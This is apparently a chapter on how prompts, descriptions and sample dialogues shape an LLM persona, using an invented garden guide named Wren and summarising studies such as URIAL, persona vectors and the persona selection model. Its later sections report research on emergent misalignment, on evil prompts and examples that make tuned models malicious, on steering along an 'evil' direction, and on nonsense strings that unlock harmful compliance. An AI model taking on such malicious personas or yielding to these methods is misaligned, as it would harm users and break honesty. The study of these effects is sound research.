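A developer who wants a guide with a touch of dry humour may get one that jokes in every line. *DIAL* tested whether the prompt could tone this down by adding a sentence that told the model how strongly to follow the description, on a scale where 0 meant ignoring it, 1 following it normally and 2 following it as strongly as possible. The added sentence barely moved any of the six models from its ordinary score. Gemma-2-9B, for example, scored 91.0 at a stated level of 0.5 and 92.8 at a level of 2.

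The milder versions do exist in the model's probabilities. Let P₀ be the distribution over the next token when the context holds only the user's request, and P₁ the distribution when it also holds the description. One can mix the two:

P_α(token) ∝ P₀(token)^(1 − α) × P₁(token)^α

At α = 0 the description has no effect, at α = 1 it works as an ordinary prompt, and at α = 2 it shifts log-probabilities twice as much. *DIAL* reports a test of this method in which Gemma-2-9B had to work a theme, such as superhero stories, into answers on other subjects. On a scale from 0 to 2, the theme scored 0.23 at α = 0.5, 1.13 at α = 1 and 1.58 at α = 2. Fluency hardly changed between the first two settings, then dropped from 1.58 to 1.28 at the third. The method requires running the model twice for every token, and developers who can only write prompts can't use it. They can ask for more or less of the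 theme in words, but varying the request from "very slightly" to "extremely" changed the theme's score by only about 0.2.

Traits also interfere with each other. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the word "authoritative" on GPT-4's social-status score depended on whether the same prompt also called the fundraiser optimistic or pessimistic, and analytical or emotional. The researchers tested only compatible traits, but real prompts can easily contain contradictions. If Wren's prompt says to keep answers short and also to explain every Latin name, the model has to favour one instruction, and a small change in the visitor's wording may decide which. The developer can prevent this by stating which instruction takes priority.

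A description doesn't always displace the Assistant, a tuned model's original character. Suppose the garden rewrote Wren as a head gardener with thirty years' experience. The model might discuss pruning in that voice but, when a visitor asked about its childhood, reply that as an AI it never had one. The simulated patient described earlier kept slipping in a similar way. Persona scores can miss this problem, because a very funny answer is still very funny if the speaker mentions that it is a language model. A model can also fail in the opposite way by claiming to be human, as when the model in Zhou and colleagues' example refused a request, speaking as a mother. Wren's preamble avoids the conflict by introducing the guide as an AI.

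## What sample dialogues add to a description

A developer who writes that a persona called Wren "keeps answers short" hasn't specified whether short means five words or fifty. "A dry sense of humour" leaves open how often Wren jokes, and whether a joke may be at the visitor's expense. The developer could spell all of this out, but the list would be long, and much of it concerns habits that people rarely put into words. One invented exchange settles many of these points at once, because every answer has a length, a tone and a way of ending.

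The two prompts below have the same description but different sample answers. The replies in the last row are also invented, and show how each sample would probably affect a capable model's answer.

| | Brisk sample | Attentive sample |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Wren is the garden's AI guide, knows trees well and has a dry sense of humour. | The same words |
| Visitor's question in the sample | Is the garden good for children? | The same words |
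| Wren's answer in the sample | Yes. We find nearly all of them by closing time. | How old are they? Small ones like the carp pond, and older ones like the maze, which we search at five. I don't know if the maze is open today, but the ticket desk will. |
| A real visitor's question | Which path should I take? | The same words |
| Likely reply | The left one. The right one is a hill. | How long do you have, and can you manage steps? With an hour, take the woodland path, which is pretty and only partly a swamp. I can't tell how muddy it is today, so ask at the gate. |

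Both replies fit the description, but it mentions none of the habits they show. With the brisk sample, Wren answers in one line and stops. The attentive sample shows Wren asking the visitor a question when the answer depends on them, and naming someone who would know if Wren doesn't.

But one example can't show where a habit should stop. After the attentive sample, Wren may ask a follow-up question when someone only wants to find the toilets. The developer can add an exchange in which Wren answers at once, or write a rule that Wren asks a question only when its answer depends on the reply. Rules also suit hazards better, because a rule against recommending any plant as food covers the whole garden, while the yew berry sample in Wren's original prompt covers only one plant.

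### Fourteen invented conversations

In 2021, Askell and colleagues tried to create a whole character from examples. Their fourteen invented conversations ran to 4,600 words and filled most of the 8,192 tokens their models could process at once, leaving about 1,500 free. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations ad hoc, before the team had built any tests. The assistant in them is always polite, helpful and accurate. It never refuses a dangerous request, resists manipulation or objects to bad behaviour, because no such situation comes up.

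The team tried the prompt on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For one test they wrote about 200 items, roughly fifty each on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and another fifty on other behaviour. Each item has a question and two answers, and the model scores a point if it favours the better answer. Raw probabilities shrink with every extra token, so the researchers compared the answers by

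I(a, q) = log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

where q is the question and a is the answer. This measures how much more likely the answer becomes once the question precedes it.

Larger models did better on these items even without the prompt, partly because the items also reward general ability. With the prompt, scores rose more steeply with size. The improvement included the items on harm, although none of the prompt's conversations shows how to handle a harmful request. The researchers also noticed, without giving a rate, that models often avoided harmful behaviour in use, and they credited the "personality" that the prompt gave the assistant. That explanation is plausible because, in ordinary writing, someone who is considerate throughout fourteen conversations is unlikely to help with a harmful request in the next one.

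The team found it ironic that the models scored best on honesty, because the same models made things up when people talked to them. It is evidently easier for a model to recognise the more honest of two answers than to produce an honest one. Some of the honesty items also reward humble wording or a suggestion to consult another source, without checking what the particular model knows.

For the toxicity test, the researchers generated 25 continuations for each of 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and scored the continuations with an automatic detector. The prompt lowered toxicity and, as mentioned earlier, stopped it from rising with model size. After toxic openings, the reduction was larger in bigger models and became clear at around 12 billion parameters.

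The fourteen conversations may be only part of the reason for this, because the researchers also changed the request when they included the prompt. In that version, a human asked for help completing the sentence to say "something non-toxic", and the assistant's reply began by promising a harmless completion. The models without the prompt received only the opening of the sentence.

Some models finished the sentence and then wrote a grateful reply from the human. This friendly text lowered the toxicity score more than the prompt itself did, so the researchers prevented the models from generating the label that marks the human's turn.

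The team's paid workers also made about 6,000 comparisons between pairs of models. A 52-billion-parameter model with only one sample conversation won 47% of its comparisons against the same model with all fourteen. At 13 billion parameters, the figure was 44%. So the other thirteen conversations seem to have helped only a little.

However, the workers were not very sensitive judges. They preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one only 55% of the time when both had the full prompt. The researchers suspected that the workers, who had brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly, were missing real differences. The workers may also have missed some of what the longer prompt added.

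On two sets of Python programming problems, small models solved fewer with the prompt than without it, apparently because it confused them, while the two largest models solved more. Here too the prompted models got extra framing. The assistant's answer began by claiming that it had tested the function and knew it was correct, and a capable model might well continue such a sentence with better code. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly reduced accuracy for models of all sizes, but the formatting of the passage had a much larger effect.

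Dialogues showing general good character also had less effect than examples of the exact skill under test. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, a prompt made from the test's own examples raised scores much more than the fourteen conversations did.

The researchers thought that prompts had a deeper limitation. A model that imitates an honest speaker may pick up only the manner, and imply, for instance, that it can book a flight. They wanted an assistant that was honest about its own abilities. (They also trained the prompt's effect into the models' weights, using a method they called context distillation.)

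### Revising Socrates

The same gap between manner and substance appears in a programming assistant called Socrates. In *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona*, Ross, Muller and colleagues (2023) describe how they built it at IBM from Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on computer code but not on conversation. Their hidden prompt had a short prologue introducing Socrates as an "expert automatic AI software engineering assistant", and two requests for code. In one, the user wants to detect palindromes and then asks how the solution works, and in the other, the user wants a factorial program.

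Socrates could hold a conversation from the start, but its manner needed work. The developers revised the prompt in steps.

| What Socrates did | Change to the prologue | Change to the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "Yes" when asked if it knew how to reverse a string, or said it didn't know | Added "eager and helpful" | None |
| Stated wrong answers as fact and resisted correction | Added "humble" | Reworded the answers to sound less certain |
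| Quizzed the user after answering | Added a rule against quizzing users or setting them work | None |
| Added scattered comments when asked to document code | None | Added an exchange with a properly documented function |

In the revised examples, Socrates introduces the palindrome code with "I think you would do something like this" instead of "Sure", and now begins its definition of a palindrome with "I believe that". In a new exchange about code the user has selected in the editor, the user calls Socrates a genius, and Socrates replies, "Well, above average."

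A prose description was enough to make Socrates more forthcoming and reduce his quizzing. Prose would have been a clumsy way to explain what the developers meant by "document", because the model already had a reasonable but wrong interpretation of the word. A single example corrected it. To encourage humility, the developers changed the prologue and the examples together, so this case doesn't show which change had what effect. They tested the changes informally and report no counts.

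The wording of the examples shows up in a later conversation that Ross and colleagues print. A user asks for a class with three methods, and Socrates begins with "I will try", much like the "I will give it a try" in the prompt. It omits one method, then apologises and adds it when the user complains. When the user asks what happens if the queue is empty, Socrates says it "thinks" Python will raise an error, which is correct.

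Socrates hedges both when its answer is right and when it is wrong. This may have served the developers' purpose of keeping users sceptical and the assistant open to correction, but the hedges don't help users decide which answers to check.

The team also made confident, insecure, kindly and arrogant versions of Socrates with what they call minor changes to the prologue and examples, but they don't publish the wording or any ratings. The humble version gives an idea of the scale of such edits. It took one adjective, a few rewritten phrases and some added exchanges.

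### How far three examples can take a base model

Codex already had extra training in code, but in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) asked how much of a tuned assistant's behaviour an ordinary base model could reproduce from examples alone.

The researchers first compared a tuned model with its base version, token by token. The tuned model, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, answered 1,000 questions. At each token, the researchers gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. On average, the tuned model's choice was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The models differed mostly on stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and on words that begin a refusal. These differences were most common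 early in an answer.

This helps explain why examples can have such a large effect. If training mainly changes how an answer opens and how its parts connect, a few sample answers can demonstrate most of that. The comparison makes the base model look slightly better than it is, because at every step it continues text that the tuned model has already started well.

Lin and colleagues' prompt, URIAL, contains a description of a helpful and harmless assistant and three questions with carefully styled answers. One question is about renewable energy, another is about how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the third is about the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. In the sample answer to the third, the assistant comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something more constructive. The whole prompt is 671 words,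 about a seventh as long as Anthropic's.

GPT-4 and an earlier ChatGPT model graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The table gives results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| What the model had | Overall score | Safety score | Average words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 2.90 | 1.57 | 162 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.18 | 1.97 | 87 |
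| Base model, examples chosen to match each question | 3.72 | 2.17 | 157 |
| Base model, URIAL with three examples | 4.33 | 4.29 | 200 |
| Base model, URIAL with eight examples | 4.37 | 4.97 | 179 |
| Tuned model | 4.47 | 5.00 | 247 |

Plain examples helped only slightly, so the quality and style of the sample answers appear to matter a great deal. But URIAL also adds a description that mentions harmlessness and the option of refusing, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the description and how much from the sample answers. Going from three examples to eight made the answers safer but lowered their helpfulness score from 4.22 to 4.08.

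With stronger base models, URIAL did better than tuning. Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its tuned version, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4.74, compared with 4.67. With only one example, the larger Llama scored 4.62. The sample answers imitate the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the judges may have favoured a familiar style. In the researchers' own check, though, human preferences agreed with the automatic ones 87.8% of the time.

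Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, reached a similar result by choosing new examples for each question. His software searched 9,716 questions with answers from ChatGPT and put the closest matches, nine on average, before the new question. Without examples, the base version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters beat an older OpenAI model in 11.4% of comparisons. It won 62.9% with randomly chosen examples and 78.4% with matched ones, so most of the gain came from seeing good answers, whether or not they matched the question. Meta's tuned version of the same model still did better, at 84.1%.

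*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) gave a less favourable assessment of URIAL. It tested URIAL on more base models with MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and each answer is scored out of ten. Tuned models scored higher in nearly every case. Llama 3 70B averaged 6.40 with URIAL, compared with 8.74 for its tuned version. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the opening questions but 5.04 on the follow-ups, where the tuned GPT-4 scored 9.03.

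The model handled follow-up questions badly partly because URIAL's examples all end after one answer, so they never show the character continuing a conversation. Adding a second question and answer to each example raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version.

Some of URIAL's success also came from the software's settings rather than its text. Lin and colleagues had set the software to choose the most likely token every time and to penalise repetition. With the same settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B (v0.2) scored 6.52 on the opening questions, against 6.99 with URIAL. Adding more high-quality examples raised the scores, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 examples.

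These base models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may need less help. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. With a few examples, a base model could give one good answer in the manner of an assistant, and its weakness was mainly in the replies that followed.

### Description or examples

Because URIAL contains a description and examples, Zhao and colleagues could test them separately. They gave Mistral 7B every combination of the three examples, including none, both with and without the description. Scores on the opening questions rose as they added examples, and the description made no clear difference.

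They then altered the examples to find out what the model was using. The table shows scores for the opening questions with three examples.

| Content of the examples | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with each other's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Questions with answers to others of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 |
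| Questions with answers to others of a different kind | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with the right answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Sample answers without their questions worked almost as well as complete examples. This is encouraging for personas, since a character's own lines show how it talks. But pairing a question with the wrong answer did more harm than leaving the question out. A wrong answer from the same category, such as one coding answer in place of another, still had a suitable style and left scores close to those with no examples, but an answer from a different category made the model much worse.

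In tuned models, a description can affect the persona more than sample dialogues do. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of making four tuned models malicious. One was a system prompt with an instruction to be evil. The other kept the usual system prompt and added eight questions with evil answers. The models then replied to 2,000 questions that people had asked chatbots online, and a judge model scored the malice of each reply from 0 to 100. The average score was 49.9 with the description and 17.5 with the examples.

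The two results are compatible. URIAL's description lists general virtues, and a base model has not been trained to follow such instructions. Tuned models have had extensive training in this, and "be evil" is an unusually clear instruction. The eight examples also had to counteract any description of an ordinary assistant in the system prompt. More examples might have worked as well as the instruction. *Belief Dynamics*, a paper on this kind of learning, reports that persona-like behaviour rises sharply as examples accumulate and reaches its full level before 128 examples.

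Neither experiment involved an ordinary character like Wren. Zhao and colleagues measured the quality of answers, and the other experiment tested malice, which tuned models have learned to avoid. For a guide with a dry sense of humour on a tuned model, a developer would be wise to use a description to state the job and its limits, and a few varied exchanges to show the voice.

### Lessons the developer did not intend

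A sample dialogue doesn't show which of its features the developer cares about. Wren's sample dialogue gives the yew's age as about 600 years. The developer included that line for its joke about gardeners, but the model may also give that age when someone asks about the oak. If the café stops selling scones, Wren will probably keep recommending them until someone edits the prompt.

According to Ross and colleagues, Socrates sometimes answered with material taken straight from the prompt or got stuck on an earlier exchange, so they added buttons that let users try again or start over. One conversation they printed seems to show Socrates copying from the prompt, though they don't remark on it. A user asks Socrates in German where it is, and it replies in German that it is Socrates and asks how it can help. The reply is a translation of the greeting that opens the sample dialogue.

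Mistakes in the examples can also carry over into the model's replies. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, swapping the answers among six examples lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 7.81 to 2.13, close to the minimum of 1. The same swap with three examples lowered it by little more than a point. A longer prompt therefore increases the influence of bad examples as well as good ones.

Examples can also contradict each other. When Han asked his base models for a brutal, foul-mouthed insult, the same model sometimes declined politely and sometimes complied. In the examples that his software had retrieved for this request, ChatGPT had refused two requests, for a dirty joke and a curse, but had complied with three others, such as a request to talk like a cat. Han suspects that this mixture made the model inconsistent, though he did not test the idea by removing either kind of example.

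Most worryingly, a few bad examples on one subject may change the model's whole character. Afonin and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues cite, report that narrow examples in the context can make a model broadly misaligned, meaning harmful or deceptive on subjects the examples didn't cover. Researchers had already found a similar effect in training, when models trained to write insecure code also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

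The experiment with eight evil answers shows part of this. The examples answered a fixed set of questions, but the malice carried over to a large and varied set of other requests. The average score was 17.5, though many of those requests left little room for evil. A smaller model given an evil system prompt scored above 50 on only 822 of the 2,000 requests.

The eight questions were general, however, so the experiment doesn't show that examples confined to one subject would have had as broad an effect. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately with human scores, at about 0.6. And the average score could be the same for a model that is slightly unpleasant throughout and one that is usually harmless but occasionally vicious.

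Li and colleagues also found that models trained on insecure code were most malicious on questions that the original model represented internally as similar to the training data. Neither the evil description nor the eight examples consistently produced that pattern. But the researchers measured similarity to the insecure code, not to the eight examples, so the malice could still have clustered around questions like those in the prompt.

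A careless line in a sample dialogue is more likely to lead Wren to invent facts than to turn it into a villain. For example, a sample might show Wren making up an opening time to please a visitor. The developer may see only a friendly answer, but it also gives the model an example of Wren inventing facts.

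## How the model infers a character from the prompt

Wren's invented opening time makes further inventions more likely because it is evidence that the speaker makes things up. Every label, description and sample reply likewise makes some speakers more plausible and others less so, and the model continues the text as the more plausible ones would.

### Several characters at once

Wren's original prompt fits more than one kind of guide. Its sample answers could come from someone who is fond of visitors and enjoys teasing them, or from someone who knows a lot about trees and prefers them to people. Either might say that the yew has seen off a lot of gardeners. They would treat a lost child quite differently, but the prompt has no example of that situation.

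Shanahan and colleagues compare a model in this position to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied a part in advance. They argue that the model maintains what they call a *superposition* of characters instead of choosing one of the candidates. The superposition is a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, and each new line makes some of them less likely or rules them out.

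Their argument for this uses the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. A person would choose an object, such as a teapot, and answer accordingly. The model only produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the model names something that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits, whereas a person who had chosen a teapot at the start would give the same answer again.

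The regenerated answers show that the model was not committed to one object, but not that all the suitable objects were equally likely. The model may have given a teapot a higher probability from the start and named a kettle only because sampling is random. Shanahan and colleagues also point out that a chatbot can commit itself by recording the object in a hidden monologue. This works only if the record stays in the context, and software that deletes earlier reasoning, as Harmony's usually does, would remove it before the next question.

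Wren's feelings about children are like the object in the game. If a visitor asks Wren about children and then regenerates the answer, Wren may be delighted by them in one version and weary of them in the other. The model then uses whichever answer stays in the transcript as evidence of Wren's character when it writes the next reply.

The inferred character also belongs to a particular time. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. When a user asks for the current champions, the model outputs "France", who won in 2018. They describe the model as playing a knowledgeable, truthful person of 2018.

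### A formula and a worked example

One can write the idea as a mixture:

P(reply | prompt) = Σ_c P(c | prompt) × P(reply | c, prompt)

The sum runs over every possible character c. The first factor is how plausible that character is given the prompt, and the second is the probability that the character would give this reply. A reply is likely if a plausible character would give it, or if many less plausible ones would.

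Suppose there are only two candidates for Wren, a sarcastic guide and an earnest helper. The description gives the sarcastic guide a share of 0.3 and the helper 0.7. Suppose also that the sarcastic guide gives a sarcastic reply 80% of the time and the helper 20% of the time. Each sarcastic reply in the sample dialogue is then four times likelier from the sarcastic guide, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four:

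new odds = old odds × 4

The odds of the sarcastic guide start at 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. One sarcastic reply raises them to 1.71, which makes the sarcastic guide's share 1.71 / 2.71, or 0.63. The table continues the calculation, and its last column repeats it for a sarcastic guide whose share starts at 0.001.

| Sarcastic sample replies | Sarcastic share, starting at 0.3 | Chance that the next reply is sarcastic | Sarcastic share, starting at 0.001 |
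|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

The third column is calculated from the mixture formula for the guide who starts at 0.3. Its values level off at 0.80 because even the sarcastic guide gives a straight answer one time in five.

The last column resembles a tuned model. Training has rewarded the helper's replies so often that the sarcastic guide starts with a tiny share. Three sarcastic examples seem to have little effect, although each multiplies the odds by the same factor as before. It takes five to bring the share to one half. This may be why a few examples can transform a base model but barely change a tuned one.

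A description can work faster than examples if it is stronger evidence of the character. An instruction to be evil rarely comes before a kind reply, so one sentence might multiply the odds of an evil character by a thousand. That would fit the earlier finding that an instruction to be evil made tuned models nearly three times as malicious as eight evil examples did.

The calculation is simplified because it treats the replies as independent once the character is fixed. A writer who has given a character one joke often repeats the formula, so the second joke reveals less about the character than the first. The order of the examples also makes no difference in the calculation, but it does affect real models. Finally, the calculation includes only two characters, while a model has far more to draw on, including many who are sarcastic only to people they like.

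### Tests of the Bayesian account

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues gave a mathematical basis for the idea that a language model infers something hidden behind its prompt. They assumed that every training document has a *latent concept*, an unstated property that runs through it, such as being a short biography. To predict a document well, a model has to work out the concept from the opening sentences. The same ability would let it work out what a list of examples has in common.

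In the paper's example, the prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt is unusual text because biographies often go from a name to a nationality but don't then jump to another person. Sample dialogue is unusual in much the same way. In Wren's sample dialogue, the visitor asks about the oldest tree, its berries and the magnolias without ever reacting to an answer.

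Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still find the right concept if each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins obscure. After n examples, the prompt multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by

exp(n × r)

where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r stays below zero, the wrong concept's weight shrinks towards nothing. In the worked example, r for the helper is −log 4, so n sarcastic replies divide the helper's relative weight by 4ⁿ. The proof also covers concepts that the examples can't fully tell apart. There, the error still falls as each example gets longer, which suggests that one long speech from Wren is better evidence of character than one "Yes".

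The researchers also trained small models on artificial text with such concepts built in. The models learned from examples in their prompts only when the training text contained these concepts, and they did better with more and longer examples. But larger models learned better from prompts even when they were no better at predicting the training text, which the theory doesn't explain. The theory also assumes that the model has learned the training text perfectly and that the prompt's concept occurred in it, so the proof doesn't cover a character unlike anyone in the training text.

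A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes this as "locating" a concept the model already has, and says the questions, the answers and even the formatting can all help. It cites the fact that models can still learn from examples with random answers. But this has limits, because the swapped answers discussed in the previous section were of an unsuitable kind and did a great deal of harm.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the account on tuned models and on personas. They used sets of 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. Their five main personas were a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian schemer, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers, and they recorded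 the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to the next question. The persona's answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the rest, so a model couldn't succeed just by agreeing.

The sharp rise mentioned in the previous section turned out to be the middle of an S-shaped curve, which is slow at first, then steep, then level. The last column of the table would have the same shape if it continued for a few more replies. However, later examples counted for less than earlier ones. The researchers described the effect of N examples with

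log(odds) = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the persona's starting log-odds, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α is a discount for repetition. With α at 0, every reply counts equally, as in the worked example. If α were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the sarcastic guide that starts at a probability of 0.001 would need about 25 replies instead of five to reach one half.

These experiments are a favourable test of the formula because Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that they expected the models to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their yes-or-no answers show which statements a character endorses but not how it talks. The formula also fits average behaviour better than individual answers.

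Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that in-context learning is not Bayesian. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert knowledge for statistical predictions, Falck and colleagues found that the models violate the *martingale property*. This property requires that a Bayesian's beliefs not change on average in response to data the Bayesian has merely predicted.

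In the two-character example, the sarcastic guide's share starts at 0.30, and the chance of a sarcastic reply is 0.38. If the model generates a sarcastic reply, the share rises to 0.63. If it generates a straight one, the share falls to about 0.10. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10, or about 0.30, the same as the starting share. A model that became more sarcastic on average just from reading its own replies would break this rule.

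Strictly, the objection applies only to data whose order carries no information, which excludes conversations. It is still evidence against reading the mixture formula as a literal description of the model's computation. But the formula can predict a model's average behavior even if the model doesn't store a list of characters and their probabilities.

### Persona directions inside the model

Researchers have also looked for personas in the model's internal activity. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, found that traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up each correspond to a direction in that activity. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the method. For each trait, it uses five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model answered the same 20 questions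 under every prompt. The researchers averaged its internal activity over the words of its answers and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activity, a technique called *steering*, makes the trait stronger, and subtracting it makes the trait weaker. If h is the activity at some layer, the steered version is

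h′ = h + k × v

where k sets the strength.

System prompts move the model along these vectors, as expected, since the vectors come from contrasting system prompts. Marks and colleagues report that examples in the context and further training do the same, which is more informative. Describing a villain in the prompt, giving examples of one and training the model to act like one all seem to affect some of the same internal mechanisms. The "evil" vector also breaks down into finer features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. These features respond to such content in ordinary training text, so the model probably had most of the components of an evil character before it was prompted to play one.

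Izawa and colleagues traced six personas in two small models to a single layer in each, and within that layer to three attention heads. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, so a description in the prompt could plausibly take effect there. Steering only those heads changed the persona with less damage to the text than steering the whole layer. When the whole layer was steered strongly, the text became incoherent but scores on a multiple-choice exam hardly changed, so someone checking only the scores might not have noticed.

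Steering also fits into the formula for examples. Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change in the persona's starting share, which adds a term to the log-odds:

log(odds) = b + γ × N^(1 − α) + a × k

Here *a* measures how strongly the persona responds to steering. In the worked example, a push that multiplied the odds by 16 would have the same effect as the first two sarcastic replies. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the models' actual probabilities and at 0.97 with the number of examples a persona needed to take over. This is a close fit, but the formula has four adjustable numbers, and the researchers tested it on new steering strengths rather than new personas. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and in one other model, steering had no clear effect at all.

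Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a representation of preference, which is more general than a trait. They had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and used the choices to score how much the default Assistant liked each task. They found a direction in the model's activity that predicted these scores. By adding it to the activity for one task's words and subtracting it from the other's, they could largely control the choice. Under six persona prompts, the average chance of picking a given task rose from about 0.05 when they subtracted the direction from that task's activity to about 0.95 when they added it.

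One of the six personas was evil, and its preferences had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15). Yet when the model played the evil character, the direction found with the Assistant weakly predicted that character's own preferences, with a correlation of 0.24. The direction seems to represent something like "tasks this character wants to do", and the persona prompt affects which tasks those are. In open-ended replies, steering along the direction made the evil character more evil and a contrarian more contrarian.

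The finding may not hold for all models or all kinds of persona. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, a similar direction predicted choices but didn't control them. When Qwen had acquired a sadistic persona through training instead of a prompt, the direction found with the Assistant carried almost no information about the sadist's preferences. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to use the same mechanisms for different characters, while a larger one can use separate mechanisms.

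### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues extended this reasoning from prompts to training. Under their *persona selection model*, a base model has learned a distribution over characters, in which a speaker labelled "Assistant" could be helpful, rude or manipulative. Training provides evidence about which character the speaker is. If training rewards an answer, the characters who would give that answer become more probable and the others less probable.

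The result is still a distribution, so the system prompt and the conversation can shift it further. In the worked example, training sets the starting share and the prompt provides evidence that changes it. Marks and colleagues describe, for example, prompts that show an assistant agreeing to one harmful request after another. The model then complies with the next request because the prompt is overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.

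Much of their evidence comes from training that had unexpectedly broad effects, as when training on insecure code made models malicious on other subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by claiming that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names is more likely to be living in that century. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on descriptions of an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German, but included no examples of its answers. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German.

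One objection is that explanations like these are easy to produce afterwards. If the insecure code had not made models malicious, a supporter could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. But under Bayes' rule, insecure code raises the odds that its author is malicious if malicious programmers are more likely than others to write it, even if they are rare. The theory therefore predicts more malice than before, though not necessarily a lot. With the bird names, the opposite result would be harder to explain, because the names hardly suggest a modern speaker.

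The Assistant also sometimes talks as if it were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the fact that many of the characters the model learned from are human. The sugar answer is weak evidence, because popular science articles routinely use those phrases and a model could reproduce them without portraying a human. The laptop claim is stronger evidence because it includes an invented fact about the speaker.

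In another test, researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model completed the phrase with making paperclips, a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that training rewarded this goal. The test shows that the model draws on such stories when it portrays an AI character. It doesn't show that the model had been hiding a plan, because the opening words already called for a secret goal.

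Evidence also comes from inside the models. Features that researchers find in a base model mostly carry over to its tuned version. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a feature linked to malice in GPT-4o was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from the base model may be easier to recognise, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

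Some model behaviour doesn't resemble that of any character. When someone asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Certain meaningless strings of text can also make a model comply with harmful requests, although nobody would expect them to persuade a person.

Marks and colleagues think the model is portraying the character badly in such cases. In their view, Haiku was combining a knowledgeable assistant with a habit of answering "no" to questions of this kind, and the meaningless strings impair the portrayal much as drink would impair an author's writing. They may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if it can explain any odd behaviour as a bad portrayal. They say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against their theory, as if an author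 had planted coded messages in a character's lines.

Under the theory, the model can also drop the character. When a user sent only "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 continued with Python code for calling a language model, apparently because the conversation looked like part of a program.

### Whether the persona accounts for the model's goals

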